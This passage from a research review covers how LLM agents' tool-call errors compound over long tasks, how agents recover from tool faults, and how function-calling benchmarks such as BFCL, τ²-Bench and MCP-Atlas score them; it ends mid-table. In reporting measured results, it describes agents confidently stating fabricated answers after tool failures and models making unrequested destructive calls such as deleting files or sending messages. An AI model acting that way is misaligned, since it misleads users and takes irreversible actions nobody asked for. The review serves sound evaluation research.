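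One mistake can also make the next more likely, because models make more errors when their own past errors are in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning. Keeping only the most recent turns helped Gemma 3 12B considerably, but an agent can't discard old results if it may need an id from ten steps earlier. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same research found that larger models are affected too, but that letting a model reason before answering removes the effect.

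Models can still complete some very long chains. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. This took 196 dependent tool calls, and the model had to copy four numbers from each call to the next. If p were 0.99, only 14% of runs would succeed. On one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though the researchers had abandoned some of these during development. The formula gives a p of about 0.998 for the runs with an answer and 0.992 for all runs.

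The errors in that test also followed patterns. Seven long runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, and when the model copied a number wrongly, the later calls in that run were wrong too.

### How a wrong id spreads

Suppose that the calendar assistant picks `evt_4830`, the company all-hands, instead of Ana's budget meeting. The calendar service accepts the update and returns:

```json
{"event_id": "evt_4830", "title": "Company all-hands",
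 "start": "2026-12-10T15:00:00Z", "duration_minutes": 45}
```

The application adds this result to the model's context, and the model tells the user that the meeting has moved. The user then writes, "Book a room for it and attach the agenda." The model needs an event id for both actions and copies `evt_4830` from the latest result. Both calls match the schema and make sense after the previous one, but they add the room and the agenda to the wrong event. A script that stored the id in a variable would repeat the error. Correcting the first call wouldn't cancel the room or remove the agenda.

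The mistake doesn't affect steps that don't use the id. If the user next asks what is on Friday's calendar, the assistant can still answer correctly. It may also notice the mistake, because the title in the result is wrong.

Agents often miss such clues. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of cooperating agents answering questions. The mistake that caused the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the end, but in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In other runs, the agents noticed they were going in circles and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

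The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake in time. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers had not yet checked its work against a second, human annotation. In the runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the original mistake within one step of the label 59% of the time.

### Separating inherited mistakes from new ones

Compounding errors are a common explanation for poor results on long tasks, but few studies test this explanation directly. *Less Is More* (2026), for example, uses it to explain the low accuracy of an agent that averaged 4.8 steps per task, but notes that the experiment didn't isolate the effect.

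Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, did isolate it, by measuring each model's accuracy in two ways. The first, p_t, is the probability that the model gets step t right when all the earlier steps in its context are correct. To measure this, the researchers replaced the model's own history with a correct one. The second, g_t, is the probability that it gets the step right in its own run, including any mistakes it has already made. The loss from earlier mistakes is then

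L_t = 1 − g_t / p_t

A loss of 0 means earlier mistakes did no harm, and a loss of 1 means the model got nothing right in its own run.

In the test, each tool took a whole number and returned another, using constants hidden from the model. The model had to choose the next tool based on whether the current number was odd or even, and copy that number into the call. If it chose the wrong tool, it got back a wrong number, which it had to use for its next choice. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all steps in tasks of each length.

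| Steps in task | Correct history (p_t) | Own run (g_t) | Loss (L_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

The model's accuracy was somewhat lower in longer tasks even with a correct history, but its own mistakes did much more damage. In six-step tasks, they reduced its accuracy from 57.2% to 17.9%, a relative drop of 69%. ALLaM-2-7B, another small model, lost 68% of its accuracy at the same length.

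Larger models made far fewer mistakes. Qwen3.6 27B made none in 298 steps, so it had none to pass on. This result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%, and by the simple formula a 1% rate would still cause most 100-step tasks to fail. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19% in six-step tasks, but with only 12 tasks, the true figure could plausibly be between 6% and 35%. In four-step tasks, six of its seven errors came at the last step and could not affect later ones, which is why its mistakes had seemed to do no damage there.

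### Why a fixed answer key hides recovery

Noorain and colleagues also measured how much worse a model performs after a mistake. They call this severity, where 0 means that the model does as well as before and 1 means that it never gets another step right. When they compared each call with a fixed list of correct calls, severity was 1, because none of the 869 steps taken after a mistake counted as correct.

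The scoring method made this result almost inevitable. After a wrong call, the answer key still requires the number that the right call would have returned. The model was never given that number and can't calculate it because the constants are hidden, so it could match the key only by luck, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000. A model that often corrected itself would therefore get the same score as one that never did.

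The researchers then rescored the same outputs, counting a call as correct if it applied the rule properly to the number the model actually had. Severity fell to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B (range 0.02 to 0.27) and 0.32 for ALLaM-2-7B (range 0.07 to 0.50), though both estimates are uncertain. So after a mistake, the models mostly applied the rule about as well as before, but to the wrong number.

Similarly, booking a room for `evt_4830` would have been sensible if it had been Ana's meeting. This suggests that preventing or finding the first mistake would help these models more than improving their judgment at later steps. The user still gets the wrong result, though, and the 69% loss is a fair measure of how often the calls missed their target.

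The test was unusually harsh because a model could not recover from a mistake, whereas a calendar assistant can search again or read an event's title. The test also provides little evidence about invented parameters or fabricated values. The only argument was a number to copy, so all 389 errors that models made with a correct history were wrong choices of tool.

### Losing track of known values

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tested longer and more complicated chains of function calls. Its FuncBenchGen software generates functions with meaningless names, and the model has to work out which ones to call and in what order to find a target value. A call with the wrong inputs returns a random number instead of an error message.

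On FuncBenchGen, GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 calls, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If every call were as hard as in the 5-call tasks, it would have solved 53% of the 10-call tasks and 28% of the 20-call tasks. The steeper decline fits Zhao's finding that steps become harder in longer tasks, although FuncBenchGen's larger tasks also have more complicated dependencies.

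In 67% to 81% of the errors, depending on the model, the model used a value it had not yet obtained, so the value was fabricated or nearly so. In another 18% to 33%, it had already obtained the right value but used a different one. In one run, for example, GPT-5 found the right number in its fifth call but used a number from an irrelevant function in its ninth. The models almost never called a nonexistent function or gave the wrong number of arguments, so a schema check would have caught very few of these errors.

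The researchers changed each function to return its own result and a list of all the values found so far. This reminder raised GPT-5's success on five-call tasks with distracting functions from 62.5% to 81.3%, even though the list contained nothing new. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The list can help a model that has lost track of a correct value, but it can't correct errors, because it also repeats any wrong values from earlier bad calls.

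### Noticing a fault and repairing it

The repair calculation assumed that models can fix visible errors and never fix silent ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3, by making tools fail on purpose and measuring how often the models noticed each kind of error. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

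Models can detect some silent faults, such as a value that conflicts with something they already know. But asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result made no clear difference. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often. The faults were in the tools, so the detection rates may not apply to a model's own mistakes.

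An agent that accepts bad data early may later make up an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from 19% to 68% of tool failures, and 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating a made-up answer.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do after something goes wrong, testing 12 models on 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Every task still had at least one way to reach the right answer. The best model solved 51% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 45% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41%. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent repeated calls or tried other tools but did not recover. In another 26.7%, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer.

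Telling the model what was wrong helped more than giving it more attempts. On a sample of 200 tasks, ten extra rounds after a failure raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint describing the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with a hint. The researchers gave hints only after they knew that the model had failed, and they already knew what was wrong with the tool. In a real application, both pieces of information are often unavailable.

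When an error is visible, an application can at least give the model a better message about it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that most of the open models they tested seldom repeated a call after a temporary failure, even though repeating it was the right response. Their software adds a message that describes the failed call and recommends retrying, correcting or stopping. This raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which mix visible and silent faults.

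The application has to detect silent faults itself. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that compares each result with what the call should normally return. If they don't match, the software adds a note explaining the problem and listing tools that might help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success on one benchmark from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

Limiting retries also makes sense. *PruneTIR* (2026) reports that models usually fix a failed call within a few turns or not at all, and that long runs of errors can make their reasoning worse. But the limit shouldn't be too low, since *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models sometimes abandon a task after a temporary error that a retry could have fixed.

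### Training models to recover

Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises a failed call but doesn't teach the model what to do next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, therefore turn failures into extra practice:

1. The model attempts a tool task several times, and the software picks out the attempts that went wrong.
2. The software adds an error message to each failed attempt. For errors of meaning, a second model writes the message. It can see the right call but has been trained not to reveal it.
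3. The model makes several new attempts from that point and learns from the ones that score best.

The researchers measured how often a model completed a task after at least one error on a multi-turn version of the Berkeley benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered over 50% of the time, and Qwen3-8B about 20%. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. With a generic error message, accuracy reached 44.0%, so the specific messages accounted for much of the gain.

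A model can respond to a visible error by inventing a parameter. In one file-management task, the untrained model kept repeating an invalid command. After ordinary training, it identified the error but then called `ls` with a `path` argument that the tool doesn't have. After recovery training, it used `find` to check where the file was before trying again.

This method mainly teaches a model to respond to error messages. During training, the second model can describe a wrong value because it has the right one. A calendar service that has moved the wrong meeting sends no such message, so the training may help much less with silent errors.

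### What happens with stronger models

The available results suggest that stronger models lose less to early mistakes, at least on short tasks. In Tian and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 solved 44% of tasks with up to three tools and 42% of those with five or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 44% to 38%, and GLM-5.1's from 49% to 34%. None of the studies cited here repeated Noorain and colleagues' comparison on the leading commercial models, and none tested the GPT-6 models.

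*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested recovery more directly by giving models partly completed tasks that already contained errors. Some errors had just occurred, while others had already affected several rounds of work. The researchers scored each model's plan, diagnosis and repair out of 100, and recorded whether the model finished the task.

| Model | Recovery score, new error | Recovery score, older errors | Tasks finished, new error | Tasks finished, older errors |
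|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 57.5 | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 44.7 | 92.2% | 91.5% |

Older errors lowered GPT-4o's recovery score by almost 7 points, but the three newer models' scores by only about 1 to 2. All four still finished over 90% of the tasks, whereas Llama 3.1 8B lost most of its accuracy in Noorain and colleagues' test. Model strength can't fully explain this difference, because even GPT-4o mini finished about 89% of the tasks with older errors. Guan and colleagues' simulated tools let a model revise its plan and try again, while Noorain and colleagues' tasks gave it no way to recover from a mistake.

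## What do function-calling benchmarks measure?

A model's score depends partly on whether the benchmark lets it recover from a mistake and partly on what the benchmark checks. Supporters of all three remedies cite benchmark scores, but some benchmarks check each call, some check only what the calls changed, and some check only the model's final answer. The same run can pass one check and fail another.

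### Three checks in one leaderboard

The best-known benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which several of the studies above used. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built it from functions and requests written by experts and users, in several programming languages. It covers single calls, several calls at once, longer tasks, and requests where the model should make no call. It has used three kinds of check.

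The oldest compares the model's call with a reference. Suppose the request is "Move evt_4821 to 3 pm on 10 December 2026 and make it 60 minutes long." The reference call is:

```python
update_event(event_id="evt_4821",
             start="2026-12-10T15:00:00Z",
             duration_minutes=60)
```

Software parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form in which spacing doesn't matter, and compares the function name, parameter names, types and values with the reference. A call fails if it contains `duration_minutes="60"` (wrong type), `timezone` (extra parameter) or `evt_4830` (wrong value). The method works for thousands of functions because none of them has to run. But the reference has to include every acceptable answer. For example, `2026-12-10T15:00:00+00:00` is the same time written differently, and it passes only if the reference includes that form.

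Another check runs the call to verify that it works in the real system, according to *BFCL-v3*, the manual of a separate benchmarking tool called EvalScope. For example, `find_events(date="2026-12-10", attendee="ana")` passes if the calendar ignores capitalization, even though the reference has "Ana". But `attendee="Anna"` also runs without an error and returns an empty list, so the check has to examine the result too. A later version of the manual lists no category for executed calls, so recent scores probably don't include this check.

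For conversations with several turns, BFCL runs the model's calls on one copy of a simulated service and the reference calls on another. A turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and the model's results include everything that the reference calls returned. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes this procedure from BFCL's source code.

Suppose the user asks to move Ana's meeting, and the reference calls `find_events` and then `update_event`. A model that makes those two calls passes. A model that moves the company all-hands to 3 pm by mistake, moves it back and then moves Ana's meeting also passes, because its final calendar matches the reference's. A model that leaves the all-hands at 3 pm fails.

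### τ²-Bench and MCP-Atlas

BFCL's user messages are fixed in advance, but in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a second language model plays a customer and replies to the agent. The agent has a written company policy and the tools of a shop (115 tasks), an airline (50) or a telecom provider (114). In the telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off on a simulated phone. The agent can't use these itself, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

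Each task has its own conditions for success, which may concern the final database, the state of the phone, particular actions, or facts that the agent has to tell the customer. The score therefore also depends on how well the agent communicates. Success fell by around 20% when agents had to guide a customer instead of using all the tools themselves. Barres and colleagues put the simulated customer's own error rate at 40% in retail (12% critical errors) and 16% in telecom (6% critical errors).

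*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Its 1,000 requests never name a tool. For each request, the model sees about 15 tools on average and needs about four of them. The researchers score only the final answer. They split the correct answer into factual claims, and a judge model scores the response 1, 0.5 or 0 on each claim. The model passes the task if its average score is at least 0.75.

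In an example from Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, a user asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of a company's most successful campaign. The correct answer has five claims, including that three campaigns tie for first place. GLM 4.5 found the paper and its abstract but searched the wrong data source for the campaigns, so it scored 0.4 and failed. GPT-5 found everything and passed. It would still have scored 1 if it had sent several malformed calls along the way.

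Bandi and colleagues did diagnose the failed tasks, using software to assign a main cause to each. Across 20 models and about 6,900 failures, 36.7% were failures of tool use:

| Main cause | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| No tool used | 10.5% |
| Failed recovery from an error | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Malformed parameters | 6.9% |

The other 63.3% were failures of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct results. Claude Opus 4.7 failed only 20.9% of tasks, and malformed parameters were the main cause of 11.8% of those failures, or about 2.5% of all tasks.

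We can't tell from these figures how many errors a schema would catch. An earlier breakdown by Scale AI grouped wrong values, missing arguments and type errors together as incorrect parameters. And because Bandi and colleagues diagnosed only failed tasks, their count leaves out any bad call that the model later corrected.

### Current scores

The table gives recent results from the three benchmarks. The MCP-Atlas scores are from Scale AI's leaderboard. The τ²-Bench scores are from an evaluation by Sierra, which developed the benchmark, as recorded in LLM Reference's *tau-bench*. Kovalenko and Redchych used the official software to produce the BFCL scores, which are averages over the benchmark's four multi-turn categories.

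| Benchmark | Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | October 2026 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | October 2026 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | October 2026 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | October 2026 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | Qwen3.5-397B | 84.4% | February 2026 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | Qwen3.5-397B | 81.5% | February 2026 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | Qwen3.5-397B | 97.8% | February 2026 |
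| BFCL, multi-turn | Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | November 2026 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | November 2026 |

The MCP-Atlas list did not yet include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Its scores have a margin of error of about two points, and under the leaderboard's ranking rule the top five models share first place. Scores from different dates may not be comparable, because in April 2026 Scale AI changed the judge model, began retrying after temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% in Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* and now scores 69.8% on the leaderboard.

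τ²-Bench has become too easy to separate the best models. In June 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, now marks the benchmark as saturated. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds a banking domain in which the agent has to find the right procedure among 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of these tasks. Given the exact documents it needed, it still solved only 40%, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty.

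### How often the verdict is wrong

A benchmark can also score a run incorrectly. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, July 2026) had three experts read the full records of 496 tasks and decide whether the agent had done what the user asked. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
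| τ²-Bench Retail | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of their other upcoming flights. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. But the benchmark failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that wrongly included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

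The agent also passed some tasks it should have failed. When another customer asked to return two orders, the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning either. It passed because the expected database was the same as the starting one. Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, eight were wrongful failures and three were wrongful passes. The experts would therefore have passed five more tasks overall, raising the agent's score by about 4.5 points.

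Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, half of which had failed. In 20 of the 25 failures, the official reason was that the final state did not match the reference. Some of these agents had skipped a required action, but others' results differed only in punctuation or in a field that didn't matter to the task. The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 disagreements on BFCL were wrongful failures, so the net effect on BFCL's scores is unclear.

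The audit covered only one agent per benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three, and the rates could differ for other models. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark as a better alternative, so they have an interest in finding faults, but others have found similar ones. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the first airline test, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra corrected many of its older tasks in March 2026, partly in response to an audit by Amazon.

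Some scores also change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and the same 95 tasks, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. On every run, a language model writes new grading criteria for each task and then judges the agent against them. The agent also behaves differently each time, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes. With the reported standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs chosen at random would typically differ by about 6 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

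### What BFCL's multi-turn score leaves out

Kovalenko and Redchych's study, published in November 2026, examines errors that BFCL doesn't count. A decoder turns the model's output into calls before the checker compares them. If a step doesn't decode, the software silently drops it, and the model loses no points if its other calls produce the right result. A decoder that doesn't suit a model can also ruin its score. The decoder registered for Phi-4-mini found no calls, so the model scored 0% in all four categories.

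Extra calls don't lower the score either, as long as the final state is right. In the 200 conversations of the basic category, where the reference solutions need 1,142 calls in total, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 86 calls that returned an error and Claude Haiku 5.5 made 103. The score doesn't count these errors. In a larger set of 4,388 logged conversations from six models, 464 calls named functions that don't exist.

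BFCL also fails a model that stops to ask a question when the reference expects a call, because the user's next message is already written and doesn't answer it. This matters most before actions that are hard to undo. Of the 734 turns in the basic category's reference solutions, 322 delete files, send messages, place orders or do something else destructive, and none asks for confirmation first. Two other categories deliberately withhold a function or a value and reward waiting for it, but no turn in any category rewards asking for permission.

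To measure the effect of unrequested actions, Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of BFCL's 128 functions and recorded what it changed. Four annotators, two of them language models, judged which changes were destructive, and the researchers counted a function as destructive if any annotator did. They then scored models a second time, counting a pass only if the model passed BFCL's own check, made no destructive calls beyond those in the reference, and didn't repeat a write, such as posting the same message twice. The table shows results for the basic category.

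| Model | BFCL score | Second score | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the leader, loses 14.5 points. The ranking of the 11 open models barely changes, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores (1 would mean an identical order). But Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model, moves from behind Llama-xLAM-2-8B to ahead of it in all four categories.

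Unrequested destructive calls were more common in BFCL tasks where a needed function was withheld. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls in these tasks, and xLAM-2-3B made 129. The models often used a destructive function in place of the missing one, and a call like this can still match the schema.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested a scripted user who answers questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, but most of the other models gained little or nothing, several because they rarely asked any. The questions that helped Haiku were requests for information, not for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed. Current models therefore lose only a few points because BFCL doesn't answer questions, but a model that learned to ask before deleting something would score lower. In earlier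 work by the same researchers, a model trained to do so lost about 1.5 points on BFCL.

Other benchmarks do reward agents for asking questions, including Scale AI's HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices missing information and asks for it. In late 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led HiL-Bench with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%.

### Which errors a score can reveal

The table applies these checks to the errors in the calendar example.

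| Error | Comparing the parsed call | Comparing the final state | Judging the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unparseable JSON | Fails | BFCL drops the step | No effect if the model recovers |
| Nonexistent tool, invented parameter, missing field or type violation | Fails | No effect if the model recovers | No effect if the model recovers |
| Fabricated value | Fails | Fails if the state or a required result is wrong | Fails if it makes the answer wrong |
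| Valid call to the wrong event | Fails | Fails unless the model undoes the change | May pass if the answer looks right |

Comparing parsed calls catches every error in the table, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. A model that writes `"60"` for `60` in a tenth of its calls gets the same score as one that moves the wrong event in a tenth of its calls. Strict mode would repair only the first model's calls. A developer needs the share of invalid calls as well as the share of incorrect ones to predict whether enforcement will help, as in the studies by Verma and by Yeats and colleagues.

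Checks of the final state suit people who care most about errors of meaning, because they detect a meeting scheduled at the wrong time even if every call was valid. But they are a poor measure of how reliable the calls were, because they hide the mistakes a model recovers from, whereas Noorain and colleagues' fixed answer key hid the recoveries. Those mistakes still use time and tokens. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, unnecessary steps used 2% to 28% of the open models' input tokens.

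*MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, reports that τ²-Bench's default accuracy leaves out runs that crash, including those that crash because of a malformed call. The researchers accepted an evaluation if at least 90% of its runs finished normally. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs crash on malformed calls and the agent succeeds in 72 of the other 90. Its score is then 80%, although it completed only 72% of the tasks. Strict mode might prevent all ten crashes, but if the agent solved only five of those ten tasks, its score would fall to 77% even though it had completed more tasks.

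The type of check also affects comparisons between code and JSON. A script may fetch the events, filter them in a loop and make one update, so it has no single call to compare with a reference. Testing code on BFCL's single-call tasks therefore measures only whether the model writes a correct call in another notation. Checks of the final state or answer can score both methods the same way if the software can run the model's output.

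## Does code do better than JSON when the two are compared directly?

Several studies have compared JSON tool calls with calls made from a script, using the same models and tools. The two methods score about the same on short requests. Code does better on tasks that involve collecting and filtering a lot of data, as long as the model has information about what the tools return and its script reaches the interpreter intact.

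### Fourteen models on the same requests

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It tested five Claude models and nine GPT models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 entries from version 4 of BFCL. In the JSON condition, the models called the tools through the provider's ordinary interface. In the code condition, the prompt contained a Python module with a typed stub for each function, and the model wrote one script that called the stubs and printed what they returned. An answer was correct if it included every required call with the right arguments.

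| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% |
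| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Mean | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, which is the paper's headline result. But the other three did so badly with code that JSON has the higher mean across all 14. Without those three, the means are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

Each score has a margin of error of about four or five points, so most of the individual models' gains could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra gained the most, 10.6 points each, but with JSON both scored well below the 2024 model GPT-4o. The paper doesn't explain why, so part of their gain may come from something in the JSON test that lowered their scores. Errors in the answer key may also have contributed, since experts disputed a fifth of the BFCL verdicts that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed.

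The scoring also doesn't test the claim that models make fewer type violations when they call typed functions. The software ignored punctuation and capitalization when it compared values, so `"60"` and `60` probably counted as the same answer.

### Scripts with broken line breaks

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points because many of their scripts didn't run. They wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a line break, so Python received something like this:

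```text
import json\nfrom stubs import find_events\nprint(json.dumps(...))
```

Python reads this as a single line and stops with a syntax error. Only scripts that fitted on one line worked.

Patel and colleagues conclude that code works for newer generations of models and not for older ones. GPT-5.4-mini doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the problem even though OpenAI released it in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't. The researchers also rule out the prompt as the cause, since it told every model to use real line breaks and GPT-5-nano did, but the same instruction could have confused GPT-5.4-mini and not GPT-5-nano.

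The cause may instead be how the model sent the script, though nobody has tested this inference. The model put its script in a shell command, `python3 -c '...'`, and sent the command as an argument of an ordinary tool call. The script was therefore a string inside JSON, where the model has to write each line break as `\n`, which the parser converts to a real line break. If the model writes `\\n` instead, the parser leaves `\n` in the script, and the script fails in this way. A model writing JSON could easily misread an instruction to use real line breaks and avoid `\n`.

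Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. In its examples of longer tasks, the model passes the script straight to a Python tool, without the shell command. On those tasks, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better with code than with JSON, and GPT-4o made every call it needed when the calls were independent, but GPT-4.1 still failed often. If escaping is the cause, the failure is partly due to JSON, and sending the script as plain text would avoid it. CodeAct did this in 2024, and OpenAI's free-text tools now allow it.

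### Long chains of calls

Patel and colleagues also selected 52 other BFCL entries with chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which each call needs a value from the one before. For chains of 12 or more calls, they report that code was 18.8 points more accurate than JSON. This is their strongest result for code, but it comes from very few tasks. Only 17 of the 52 chains had six or more calls, and only ten had 13 or more.

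Across all the chains, JSON was slightly ahead, with a mean of 87.9% against 85.3% for code. This difference is due to GPT-4.1, which scored 98.1% with JSON but 40.4% with code. Without GPT-4.1, code leads by 88.8% to 87.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5% with JSON and 73.1% with code, contrary to the paper's claim that every Claude model did at least as well with code as with JSON in all its tests.

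A more serious problem is that the functions only returned their own arguments. In one example, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7 and use it as the side of a square. The circumference function returned only the radius, so the script ignored the result, calculated `2 * math.pi * 7` itself and passed that number to the next function.

This means the test measured whether a model could write the right series of calls when it could work out every value on its own. It didn't measure the main advantage that supporters claim for scripts, which is passing results between calls in variables. Scripts could also use Python for the arithmetic, while a model making JSON calls presumably had to do it unaided, which may explain some of the gain on long chains.

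The calendar assistant couldn't work like this. If `find_events` returned only the date and Ana's name, no calculation would produce `evt_4821`.

The chains do give some evidence that code is faster. With code, 13 of the 14 models finished sooner, typically in about half the time. The exception, GPT-5, took 2.8 times as long because it reasoned at length before writing. Code also needed 1.5 times as many input tokens because the prompt had to explain how to write the scripts.

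### Many calls at once

Other tasks asked for 7 to 48 independent calls, such as looking up the population of each country on a list. The models averaged 98.2% with code and 96.0% with JSON, and ten of the 14 made every call with both methods. GPT-5 had the largest difference, scoring 96.9% with code but 71.9% with JSON, because with JSON it started leaving out calls once a task needed more than 13.

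The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 5 longer lists. With JSON, it made every call on lists of up to 70. It got 75% of tasks right when they needed 72 calls, and none when they needed 100. With code, it made all 100 calls, since a loop is no harder to write for 100 countries than for 10. GPT-5.6 Sol also made all 100 with JSON, so the limit depends on the model and isn't inherent to JSON tool calling. Few applications need 70 calls in one reply.

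Code also used fewer tokens than JSON when there were more than about 26 calls, though it used more when there were fewer. At 48 calls, code used a total of 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

These results conflict with those of the main test, where code scored 14.1 points lower than JSON on requests that needed several independent calls. Patel and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the broken line breaks.

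### A prompt full of other tools

Patel and colleagues ran 31 requests twice, first with only the relevant tool definitions in the prompt and then with 128 definitions, to see whether unrelated tools distract the models. The table gives the means across all 14 models.

| Definitions in the prompt | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
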